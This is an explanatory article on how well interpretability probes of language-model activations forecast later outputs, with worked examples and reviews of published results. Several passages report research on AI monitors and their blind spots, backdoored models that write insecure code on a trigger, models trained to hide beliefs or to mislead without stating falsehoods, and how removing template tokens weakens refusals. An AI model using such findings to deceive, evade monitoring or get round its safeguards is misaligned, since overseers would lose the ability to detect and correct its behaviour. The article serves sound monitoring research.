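# How reliably interpretability probes predict a language model's later outputs when the context changes

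## What a probe reads and what it is asked to predict

An interpretability probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it turns input text into output text. Training the probe does not change the model. The probe returns a score for a label, such as whether a statement is true, whether a request is harmful, or whether the model is about to refuse. Probes take little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations, and developers now use them as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect when users ask Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used a probe while testing Claude Mythos to detect whether the model internally represented its situation as a test. Such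 uses raise the question of how well a score taken at one moment predicts what the model does later, in the same conversation or a different one.

### From tokens to activations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one, often with some randomness, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A long answer takes hundreds of these steps, each of which depends on all the tokens so far. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the next-token probability as Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where x is the context, λ(x) is the vector the model computes for it, and γ(y) is a fixed vector for the candidate token y.

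Most current models are transformers. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. Both parts read from the vector and add their results back to it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, put the update for token t at layer l in one line:

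h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. The small model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has 29 activations per token, each 2,048 numbers long. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of a prompt can hold information about the whole prompt but can't be changed by later text.

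### Fitting a probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects texts with known labels, runs the model on each of them, and saves the activation h at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out near 1 for positive examples and near 0 for negative ones. Take a model whose activations have only two numbers, and suppose that training gave w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1. For the activation h = (2, 1) the sum is 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 1. This raw score is the logit, and the sigmoid turns it into a probability of 0.73. For h = (2, 3) the logit is −1 and the probability 0.27, since the second number counts against the label. The usual training rule, cross-entropy loss, charges the probe the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. A reading of 0.73 costs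 0.31 if the label was positive and 1.31 if it was negative.

Researchers still have to choose the layer, the token and the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, train one probe per layer at the last token before the answer begins and keep the layer that best separates refusals from compliance. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) searches over both layers and token positions, then evaluates the best probe only once on test data. Choosing the best of many probes on the test data itself would overstate how well that probe performs.

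A probe's results depend on which token's activation it reads. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) read the activation at the full stop after a statement. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. If the positives are (3, 1) and (1, 1) and the negatives are (0, 1) and (0, 3), the averages are (2, 1) and (0, 2), and the difference-in-means direction is (2, −1). A new activation's score is its dot product with that vector. Marks and Tegmark prefer this method for finding the direction of a concept because logistic regression (the fitting procedure above) tilts its weights to avoid interference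 from any other feature that overlaps with the one of interest. The tilted direction may classify the training data better but be a worse estimate of the concept's direction in the model.

### How to score a probe

Suppose a probe scores three harmful requests 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four harmless ones 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags two of the three harmful requests (67% recall) and one of the four harmless ones (a 25% false positive rate). Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false positive without reducing recall. Lowering it to 0.35 flags all three harmful requests, and the false positive remains.

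AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The example has twelve such pairs, and the probe's scores put eleven in the right order, which gives 0.92. A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless when positive cases are rare. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

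All these figures hold for the data they were measured on. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on. In one control, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely text. It did well at sorting true from false Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be the unlikely ones. Kramár and colleagues build such shifts into their evaluation by training on short prompts and some multi-turn conversations, then introducing long prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) only at the test.

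### Where the method comes from

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a way to take measurements at many points in a network without disturbing it. They studied image classifiers, including ResNet-50, where the error of a probe trained to name the object in a picture fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier ones, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, probes on a network with random, untrained weights reduced the error from 8% to 2%, which shows that a probe can read a label from a network that has learned nothing about it.

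The step from pictures to truth came with Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They looked for a truth direction without using any labels. Their method takes a yes-no question, attaches "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and fits a probe whose two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, should add up to 1. The loss is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

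The second term prevents the probe from always answering 0.5, which would satisfy the first. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Another test placed wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

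Marks and Tegmark studied how LLaMA-2 models represent plain statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". The representations of true and false statements separated visibly along a line. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. But at one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the axis that separated true from false statements about cities was almost at right angles to the axis for the same statements with "not" added.

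These early language-model results came mostly from isolated sentences or short question-answer pairs. The researchers supplied the text and the probe scored it, so the model didn't have to generate anything, whereas in a conversation it writes half the text.

Linear probes rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch connect this hypothesis to measurement with probes and to control by intervention. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a layer stores features linearly from the claim that a linear readout can recover them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

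The linear representation hypothesis is false in its strong form, which says that every feature is a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is well supported and therefore hard to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that such claims have a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best example is a model trained on the board game Othello, where probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% accuracy, compared with 62–75% for probes for "black" and "white" pieces on the same boards.

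### Four targets that look alike

A probe learns to predict whatever its labels measure. In safety work, four kinds of label are easy to confuse: whether a statement is true, what the model will say, whether the model is following an instruction to deceive, and whether the user's request is harmful. A few hypothetical cases show how they differ.

| Case | Statement true? | What the model says | Following an instruction to deceive? | Request harmful? |
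|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the capital of Australia, it answers correctly | Yes | "Canberra" | No | No |
| Same question, honest mistake | No | "Sydney" | No | No |
| Told to mislead the user, it obeys | No | "Sydney" | Yes | No |
| Asked how to break into a neighbour's house, it explains accurately | Yes | Instructions | No | Yes |
| Same request, it refuses | No factual claim made | A refusal | No | Yes |

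If a training set contains only the first and third cases, accuracy on that set cannot distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for deception. Marks and Tegmark limit "truth" to the factual accuracy of a statement, excluding both dishonest opinions and obedience to a prompt that asks for a wrong answer. The misleading-prompt test of Burns and colleagues depends on a difference between truth and output, since a probe that tracked what the model was going to say would have failed along with the model. The probes in *Where's the Plan?* (2026) instead predict the token that the model will generate several places ahead, whether or not it is true. The paper reports a usable signal in particular tasks such as rhyming but none in general text.

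Models fail to refuse harmful prompts, or refuse harmless ones, often enough to matter when a probe for harmfulness is used to predict refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses 11,000 prompts with complete, labelled responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model failed to refuse 37.3% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. These rates imply that a probe that identified harmful requests perfectly would still mispredict refusal about one time in five.

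### Three claims about one reading

A probe might read a user's request just before the model begins to answer and predict whether the model will refuse. A good test score for this probe may be used to support any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

Decodability is the most modest of these claims. It means that the activations at a given point contain information that separates requests the model refuses from requests it accepts. Zhao and colleagues give good evidence for it in three chat models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the chat template, the fixed markers that software adds after the instruction. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model went on to accept mostly resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they resembled other requests the model accepts.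 Moving the probe by those few tokens therefore changes its target from harmfulness to refusal. Even there, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* notes, finding a direction with a probe doesn't establish that the model uses it.

Prediction is the stronger claim that a probe's reading forecasts the response the model will actually produce in this run. That response is many tokens long, and a refusal may be partial or take the form of a change of subject. Miao and colleagues therefore measure refusal twice, once as the balance between refusing and complying words in the first-token probabilities, and once over the whole response. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* shows that the opening and the full response can be only loosely related. It uses the model's own probability of beginning with "I can't", which opens about 88% of its refusals, to distinguish refused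 prompts from answered ones, and gets an AUROC of 0.764. Some of the shortfall comes from refusals that open with other words, but none comes from probe error, because the probability is read directly from the model's output.

The strongest claim is transfer, meaning that a probe's reading keeps its meaning in another context. A developer might rely on an old reading after the context has changed, or use the same probe to take a new one. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, adding a sentence of emotional self-disclosure before otherwise unchanged requests raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmless requests from 17.19% to 21.35%. A reading taken without the added sentence could not have registered this change. New readings did move towards refusal, on average, along a direction fitted only to requests without the sentence. This is mildly encouraging for the probe, but an average shift does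 not establish that it can identify which requests the model will refuse. Later turns of a conversation can also change the activations much more than one added sentence does.

Even a small change of context can affect whether a model refuses. When Zhao and colleagues removed only the template tokens after the instruction, Llama-3-Instruct-8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions dropped from 96.0% to 58.9%. A probe fitted to the last template token would have had no activation to read after the removal. One fitted to the end of the instruction would have returned the same score in both cases, because the removed tokens came later and could not affect the activation there.

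## Why one reading cannot settle later behaviour

A probe usually reads one vector at one moment. The model's later behaviour also depends on the rest of its context, on inputs it has not yet received and on random sampling of tokens. This limits how well any probe can predict that behaviour, even if it is perfectly trained.

### What one activation leaves out

A model with fixed weights assigns the same probabilities to the same text every time, so until a user or a tool adds something new, the text so far determines how likely each continuation is. To avoid reprocessing that text at every step, the software stores two vectors for each earlier token at each layer, a key and a value, which attention uses to find and retrieve information from that token. This cache determines the same probabilities as the text itself, but a single activation, from one layer at one token, may not be enough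 to determine them.

In *The Belief State Transformer*, Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) call a vector a belief state for a partial sequence if some randomised function of that vector alone can sample the rest of the sequence with the right probabilities. They prove that a model can predict the next token perfectly from a vector that is not a belief state. In a made-up language, for example, every sequence starts with A or B at random, continues with ten full stops, and ends by repeating the first letter. After the third full stop, the next token is certain to be another full stop, so the vector there needs to encode only that. The model can still use attention to retrieve the first letter from the cache when it has to repeat it. A probe on the vector at the third full stop might therefore do no better than chance at predicting the last letter, even though the first token already determines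 it.

The theorem establishes only that such models exist, and there are arguments both ways about whether ordinary models are like this. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* points out that two histories with the same next token may lead to different tokens later, so training on next-token prediction rewards a model for distinguishing them. But the proof it draws on concerns recurrent networks, which must carry everything forward in one state. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) notes that a transformer's ability to look back at earlier positions removes any built-in pressure to compress the history into a single vector. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a separate training objective to create this pressure.

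*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for almost every setting of the weights, two different prompts never produce exactly the same final vector at the last token. Billions of comparisons on six models found no collisions. This seems to contradict all of the above. If every prompt has its own vector, a function with unlimited computing power could recover the prompt from the vector and work out everything the model might do next. In the made-up language, the vector at the third full stop after A would differ at least slightly from the vector at the third full stop after B.

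A linear probe can make little use of a difference between activations that is tiny or that changes form from prompt to prompt. Even the reconstruction algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the activations at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise distinguishes whether a unique answer exists from how hard it is to compute. The proof also treats activations as exact numbers, whereas computers round them. An activation of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each has at most 2^32,768 possible values. With a vocabulary of 2^17 tokens (about 131,000), there are 2^34,000 texts of 2,000 tokens, so some of them must share a vector.

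### Inputs that have not arrived yet

Even a perfect belief state would leave the forecaster dependent on other people. Let h be the activation, Y the event that the model complies with a request some turns later, and x whatever arrives in between, such as the user's next messages or a tool result. Then

P(Y | h) = Σₓ P(Y | h, x) · P(x | h).

The first factor is how the model responds to each possible input. The second is how often each input arrives, which depends largely on who is using the model.

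Suppose that after a given activation, a model complies with probability 0.8 if the user presses it and 0.1 if not. In the training conversations, users press 10% of the time, so the correct forecast is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17, and a well-trained probe returns it. The developer then releases the model to users who press 60% of the time, which raises the correct forecast to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.52. The probe still returns 0.17 because the model and the activation haven't changed.

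Estimating the two conditional probabilities separately would help, because 0.8 and 0.1 stay valid for a new group of users as long as the model responds to pressure in the same way. The overall probability then lies between 0.1 and 0.8 whatever the share of users who press, and it is 0.8 for an attacker who always presses. Better training on the old conversations would not help, since 0.17 was correct there. Taking a new reading after the user's message would avoid guessing whether the user will press, but it would shorten the lead time.

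Even if nothing is added to the context after a probe reading, the model's output can vary because it is sampled. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, ran reasoning models ten times on each prompt. Their target was the probability that another run gives the same answer, since identical prompts can lead to different answers. Sampling also limits how well a probe can score when outputs are graded yes or no. If a model complies with probability 0.7 on half of all prompts and 0.3 on the other half, a probe that recovered these probabilities exactly would reach an AUROC of only 0.70. A low score can therefore result from randomness in the model's outputs as well as from a bad probe.

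### Readable does not mean used

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a task a probe can learn by itself. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained probes to predict the tags from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the difference between a probe's accuracy on real parts of speech and its accuracy on the random tags.

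| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score about equally well on the real task. But the network's score is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network can do nearly as well at predicting meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang add that if activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. The injectivity theorem makes this a real concern for current models.

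A control task needs to match the shortcut that a probe could use. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that random word tags are suitable controls for properties of words, but that the right control for whole sentences is less clear. In a model's written reasoning, one possible shortcut is position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a reasoning chain into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by telling early from late. To test this, the paper trains control probes on real labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they use more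 information than position alone.

Passing such a control still doesn't show that the model uses the information. Belinkov explains that researchers train the probe after the model, and nothing in the probe's training checks what the model does with the property. He cites experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which probes could predict a property even though it had the same value in every one of the model's training examples, so learning it couldn't have helped with the task. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.99 for a label in the Pythia models, but pushing activations along the same direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage.

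A probe used for monitoring only has to predict the model's output, so it can work even if it reads a feature the model does not use. It predicts well as long as that feature is correlated with whatever does drive the output. But a change of context may break that correlation, and the probe's training does not show whether it will.

The problem remains even when the model represents the concept cleanly. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) consider activations made up of features that the concept causes and features that merely accompany it. The features that the concept causes are enough to classify every example correctly. They prove that a maximum-margin probe, which leaves the widest gap between the two classes, still uses the accompanying features if those features also separate the examples nearest the boundary. Under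 mild conditions, logistic regression approaches the same solution if trained long enough.

Suppose the nearest positive example is (1, 1) and the nearest negative one is (−1, −1), where the first number measures the concept and the second measures a feature that only accompanies it. A probe that uses only the first number leaves each point at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Weighting both numbers equally increases that distance to √2, about 1.41, so training that maximises the distance produces equal weights. Now suppose the context changes and the positive example becomes (1, −2). The concept is present as strongly as before, but the probe's score is (1 − 2)/√2 ≈ −0.71, so it classifies the example as negative.

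Real activations don't divide so neatly, so Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction without these assumptions on the language model RoBERTa. They used a classifier that judged whether two sentences contradict each other and a probe that detected negation words, which often accompany contradictions. The classifier didn't use negation, so deleting the probe's directions from its activations shouldn't have reduced its accuracy. But its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probe's data. The probe had evidently also detected features of contradiction. For evaluation, Kumar and colleagues recommend scoring the probe separately on the minority of examples where the usual correlation doesn't hold.

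### Truth, belief and common opinion

When a probe is trained to detect truth, the other features that accompany truth in its training data are hard even to list. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30b to separate true statements from false ones. The last-layer probe was right 82.6% of the time on scientific facts, a subject absent from the training data. On negated versions of such facts, like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was 40.8%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to 52.6%, or 60.1% at the best of three layers. The method of Burns and colleagues, which trains a probe without labels, did no better than 57% on pairs of plain and negated sentences. At the last layer, its probe mostly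 detected negation, with an average output of 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones.

They go on to argue that better data would not fully solve the problem. Researchers can train only on sentences that they can label without dispute, and among those, truth nearly coincides with other properties: "true and commonly believed", say, or "accepted by the scientific community". A probe for any of these would pass the same tests. Doing without labels doesn't help, because for any sentence x and property P,

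Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

Burns and colleagues' consistency rule, that the two probabilities should add up to 1, therefore fits a mixture of truth and popularity as well as it fits truth alone.

An accurate probe does not necessarily measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's opinions, and he buys shares according to his own opinions. Following the philosopher Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann hold that an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong.

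The experiments on negation show that particular probes on one model failed, and richer training data might fix that. The conceptual argument is more general, but it would apply to any classifier, since no finite set of examples picks out exactly one concept. The practical question is how many rival concepts researchers can rule out, and they can rule out quite a few. They can separate truth from common belief by using popular misconceptions, which experts can label. Marks and Tegmark separated truth from likelihood in a similar way. "Accepted by the scientific community" is harder to rule out because the labels come from that community. This is a serious obstacle to learning things from a model that people don't already know, but it hardly matters for detecting errors about known facts, such as the capital of Australia.

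In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) respond to their own criticism by proposing four standards for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence (it should not mark both a statement and its negation as true), uniformity across topics, and use by the model in producing its output. Herrmann and Levinstein treat each standard as a matter of degree and leave open whether language models have beliefs at all.

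Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, comes closest to a direct test, using 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. All four lie detectors in the study improved on ordinary prompted lying as models became more capable, but every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the study had selected beliefs that such reasoning reveals. The results support Cooney's conclusion that current detectors can't justify confident claims about what a model believes. However, beliefs that researchers train into a model may differ from those it acquires in the usual way, so probes haven't been shown to miss the usual kind.

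Even a perfect belief probe would not be enough to monitor deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. A probe that detects statements the model represents as false would miss this kind of deception.

### Unfamiliar activations and changed relations

A new context can make a probe fail in two ways. The activations may be unlike any in the training data, so the probe has to extrapolate to cases where nobody has tested it. This is called covariate shift. The relation between the activations and the label may also change, even if the activations resemble those in the training data, which is called concept shift. A single change of context can cause both.

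Developers can look for unfamiliar activations without any labels. A common check takes the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the training activations and computes

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

The distance d measures how far a new activation is from the average, scaled by how much the training data vary in each direction. A large d suggests that the probe may be unreliable, but this can be a false alarm, since an activation can be unusual in a direction unrelated to the label.

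The formula contains h but not Y, so it cannot detect a change in the relation between them. When users press more often, only that relation changes. If 1,000 training conversations and 1,000 deployed ones all have the same activation, the check returns the same distance for all of them, even though compliance rises from about 170 conversations to about 520. The accompanying features of Kumar and colleagues can cause the same problem. If the training data included a few examples where the usual correlation broke, such examples look familiar, and the check does not flag them when they become common. A more sophisticated measure of unfamiliarity would not help, because the activations carry no sign of the change.

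A developer can test whether a forecast still holds by checking outcomes. Among 100 conversations with a forecast of 0.17, about 17 should end in compliance, give or take 4. If the developer checks 100 deployed conversations and finds that 52 ended in compliance, the forecast no longer holds. But the developer learns this only after the conversations have happened, and testing a forecast of rare behaviour takes far more than 100 conversations.

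### A forecast with its conditions attached

In theory, a probe can give a probability of later behaviour if the claim names a lead time and a population of contexts. For example, "Among this service's customer conversations, 17% of those with this reading lead to compliance within three turns" can be checked against outcomes. "This reading means the model will comply" specifies neither the lead time nor the population. Levy and colleagues' definition of the task requires every forecasting problem to specify a set of related prompts and a statistic of the model's answers to them. Their forecaster reads a whole reasoning chain instead of one activation, but to transfer it from two datasets to a third, they still trained it on the new data for up to 600 more steps.

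A guarantee would require P(Y | h, x) to be close to 0, or close to 1, for every possible later input x. Accuracy on recorded conversations can't establish that, because the recordings contain only the inputs that arrived.

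## How well early activations predict the rest of a run

The easiest way to test a probe's predictions is to save an activation, let the model finish its answer, and compare the prediction with what the model wrote. Researchers have done this for single tokens, for whether an answer is right, and for the average activation over a whole answer. They have also tried to predict what the model would answer if it ran again. Many of the scores are well above chance, but a predictor that doesn't use the activations can often do well too.

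### The text-only baseline

Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, and half the problems are easy. Someone who can tell easy problems from hard ones by reading them can be right 80% of the time by predicting success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one. A probe with 80% accuracy on these problems may therefore have learned only to tell easy problems from hard ones. To find out, researchers can train a second predictor on the text of the prompts alone and compare its accuracy with the probe's on the same problems.

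The prompt and the model's weights fully determine the activations the probe reads. But the activations can make information about this particular model easier to read, such as which problems it tends to get wrong. If a predictor that sees only the text does just as well, the probe may only be classifying prompts by topic or difficulty. That wouldn't make its forecasts less accurate, but it would mean the probe couldn't warn of a failure on a problem that looks easy.

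The result also depends on how good the text-only predictor is. One that only counts the words in the prompt is easy to beat, but a second language model that reads the same prompt is much harder.

### Early forecasting experiments

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict tokens two or more places ahead from the activation for a single token in GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters. They used linear approximations and interventions on the model. At some layers, the forecasts matched the model's own later predictions more than 48% of the time. That is far better than guessing from the whole vocabulary, but text is often predictable a few words ahead, as in "once upon a time." A later paper, *Where's the Plan?*, narrowed the result by finding no usable signal in general text.

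*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) moved from predicting single tokens to predicting properties of the whole response, such as its length. The probe reads the model's activations on the prompt before the model has written anything. The paper argues that if such a probe makes non-trivial predictions, the model must be planning its response. This doesn't follow without a text-only baseline. For example, the text of the prompt is enough to predict that a request for a 500-word essay will get a longer response than a question about a capital city.

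In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested linear probes on backdoored models, which they had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt and then to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. The probes predicted the harmful behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. Someone who knew the trigger could have made the same predictions from the prompt. The result is still notable because the researchers had fitted the probes on generic pairs of sentences that didn't contain the trigger. But planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect, and Cooney's results with hidden beliefs show that success with one kind doesn't carry over to every other.

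### Predicting success before the answer begins

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* uses linear probes to predict whether a model will solve a maths or coding problem. The probes read activations at one of the last tokens of the chat template, before the model starts its answer. That answer could run to 3,000 tokens for the smaller maths models and 131,072 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with three reasoning settings. In most of the maths tests, the model answered each problem five times and succeeded if its most common answer was right. The paper includes two baselines throughout that use only the text of the prompt. One counts the words in the prompt. The other, TF-IDF, uses the frequency of each word in the prompt and gives more weight to words that are rare in other prompts.

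The table gives the AUROC of the probe for GPT-OSS-20B, with the TF-IDF score in brackets.

| Test set | Problems | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 0.848 (0.771) | 0.842 (0.781) | 0.855 (0.783) |
| AMC (school competitions) | 2,975 | 0.793 (0.692) | 0.735 (0.649) | 0.691 (0.625) |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 1,319 | 0.767 (0.670) | 0.660 (0.580) | 0.680 (0.627) |
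| AIME (a harder competition) | 30 | 0.731 (0.602) | 0.600 (0.528) | 0.375 (0.339) |

The probe beats the word-frequency model in all twelve comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.13, so it detects something that simple text statistics miss. On MATH, however, those statistics account for most of the probe's advantage over guessing.

The paper reports that the average AUROC over MATH, GSM8K and AIME falls from 0.78 to 0.64 as the model reasons for longer, and concludes that extended reasoning makes success harder to predict from the prompt. About four-fifths of this fall comes from AIME. At its high reasoning setting, the model fails only one or two of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUROC there depends almost entirely on where the probe ranks those one or two. On MATH, the largest test set, the AUROC does not fall. The decline on AMC is much better evidence for the conclusion, because it is measured on nearly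 3,000 problems. The conclusion is also plausible because a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to recover from a bad start.

For other models, the text-only baselines sometimes predict better than the probe. Word count predicted the success of Qwen2.5-1.5B's single most likely answer with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the probe. On coding problems, the word-frequency model scored 0.83 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and the probe scored 0.81. The probe's highest coding score, 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, was only 0.05 above the word-frequency model's.

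Word frequencies are a crude measure of difficulty, so a probe could outperform them just by recognising difficulty better. The AMC problems allow a stricter check because they come with difficulty ratings based on school students' results. Probes predicted these ratings well, with a Spearman correlation between 0.83 and 0.87 (1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated). But for GPT-OSS-20B, the success probe predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did at every reasoning setting, so it must use some information beyond how hard people find a problem.

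The paper also used the probes to choose which of five models or settings should answer each problem, scoring each option by its predicted chance of success minus a penalty for cost. On MATH, always using GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning gave 92.0% accuracy for $40.00, while choosing by probe gave 92.1% for $12.56. A competing method that estimates difficulty from text embeddings, vectors that summarise the prompt, also reached 92.0%, but it sent 94% of the problems to the most expensive option and cost $38.60. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the activations are worth reading. The stakes are low, though, since a wrong forecast usually wastes a few cents or leads to one wrong answer.

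The probes perform worse on problems from a dataset they weren't trained on. For GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.656 on MATH, while a probe trained on MATH scored 0.860. Even the word-frequency model scored higher than the transferred probe, at 0.783, because it was trained on MATH.

### Reading activations during the reasoning

A probe that reads later in the run might do better, because the model has begun to work on the problem. David (2025) tested this in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* with Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. He used 1,500 problems from MATH, half easy (levels 1 and 2) and half hard (levels 4 and 5). After 4, 8, 16 and more reasoning tokens, up to 512, he averaged the last layer's activations over the four most recent tokens. He then compressed the average to at most 128 numbers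 and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the final answer would be right.

After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.76. A baseline that combined the model's uncertainty about its next token with the length of the reasoning so far scored at most 0.59. David concludes that, within a few tokens, the model assesses its chance of success.

The baseline is a poor test of this conclusion because it contains almost no information about the question. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only a problem's difficulty label (easy or hard) would have an accuracy and an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe's accuracy is no higher than that, and its AUROC is only 0.07 higher. Four tokens of reasoning are also too few to contain any real work on a problem, so at that point the probe mostly uses information from the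 question.

There is some signal beyond the easy-hard split. Among easy problems, the probe scored 0.77 after four tokens and 0.84 after 32. Among hard ones, it scored 0.72 and 0.76. But level 1 and level 2 problems still differ in difficulty, as do algebra and geometry problems, and David did not train a text-only predictor within each group. The word-frequency model in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* scored between 0.76 and 0.78 on MATH for several other models, which suggests that a text-only predictor would have come fairly close to the probe here too.

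Another problem is that the model had to stop after 512 tokens, and reasoning models often need more than that for a hard question. If an unfinished answer counted as wrong, the probe was partly predicting whether the model would finish within the limit.

The score stayed around 0.8 past the hundredth reasoning token and then declined. David shows that this decline is largely a selection effect. Runs on easy problems finish early, so the later readings cover only the harder ones, and by 512 tokens 566 of the 1,500 runs remain. Among long runs alone, the AUROC of the early readings stayed above 0.84.

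### Forecasting the average activation of an answer

In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) forecast the activations of a model's answer rather than a property chosen in advance, such as correctness. They had Qwen3.5-9B answer 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations four times each. For each answer, they averaged the activations at one middle layer over all its tokens. They then trained several kinds of predictor to forecast this average from the prompt's activations. The forecast is made before the answer begins and covers all of it, up to 4,096 tokens.

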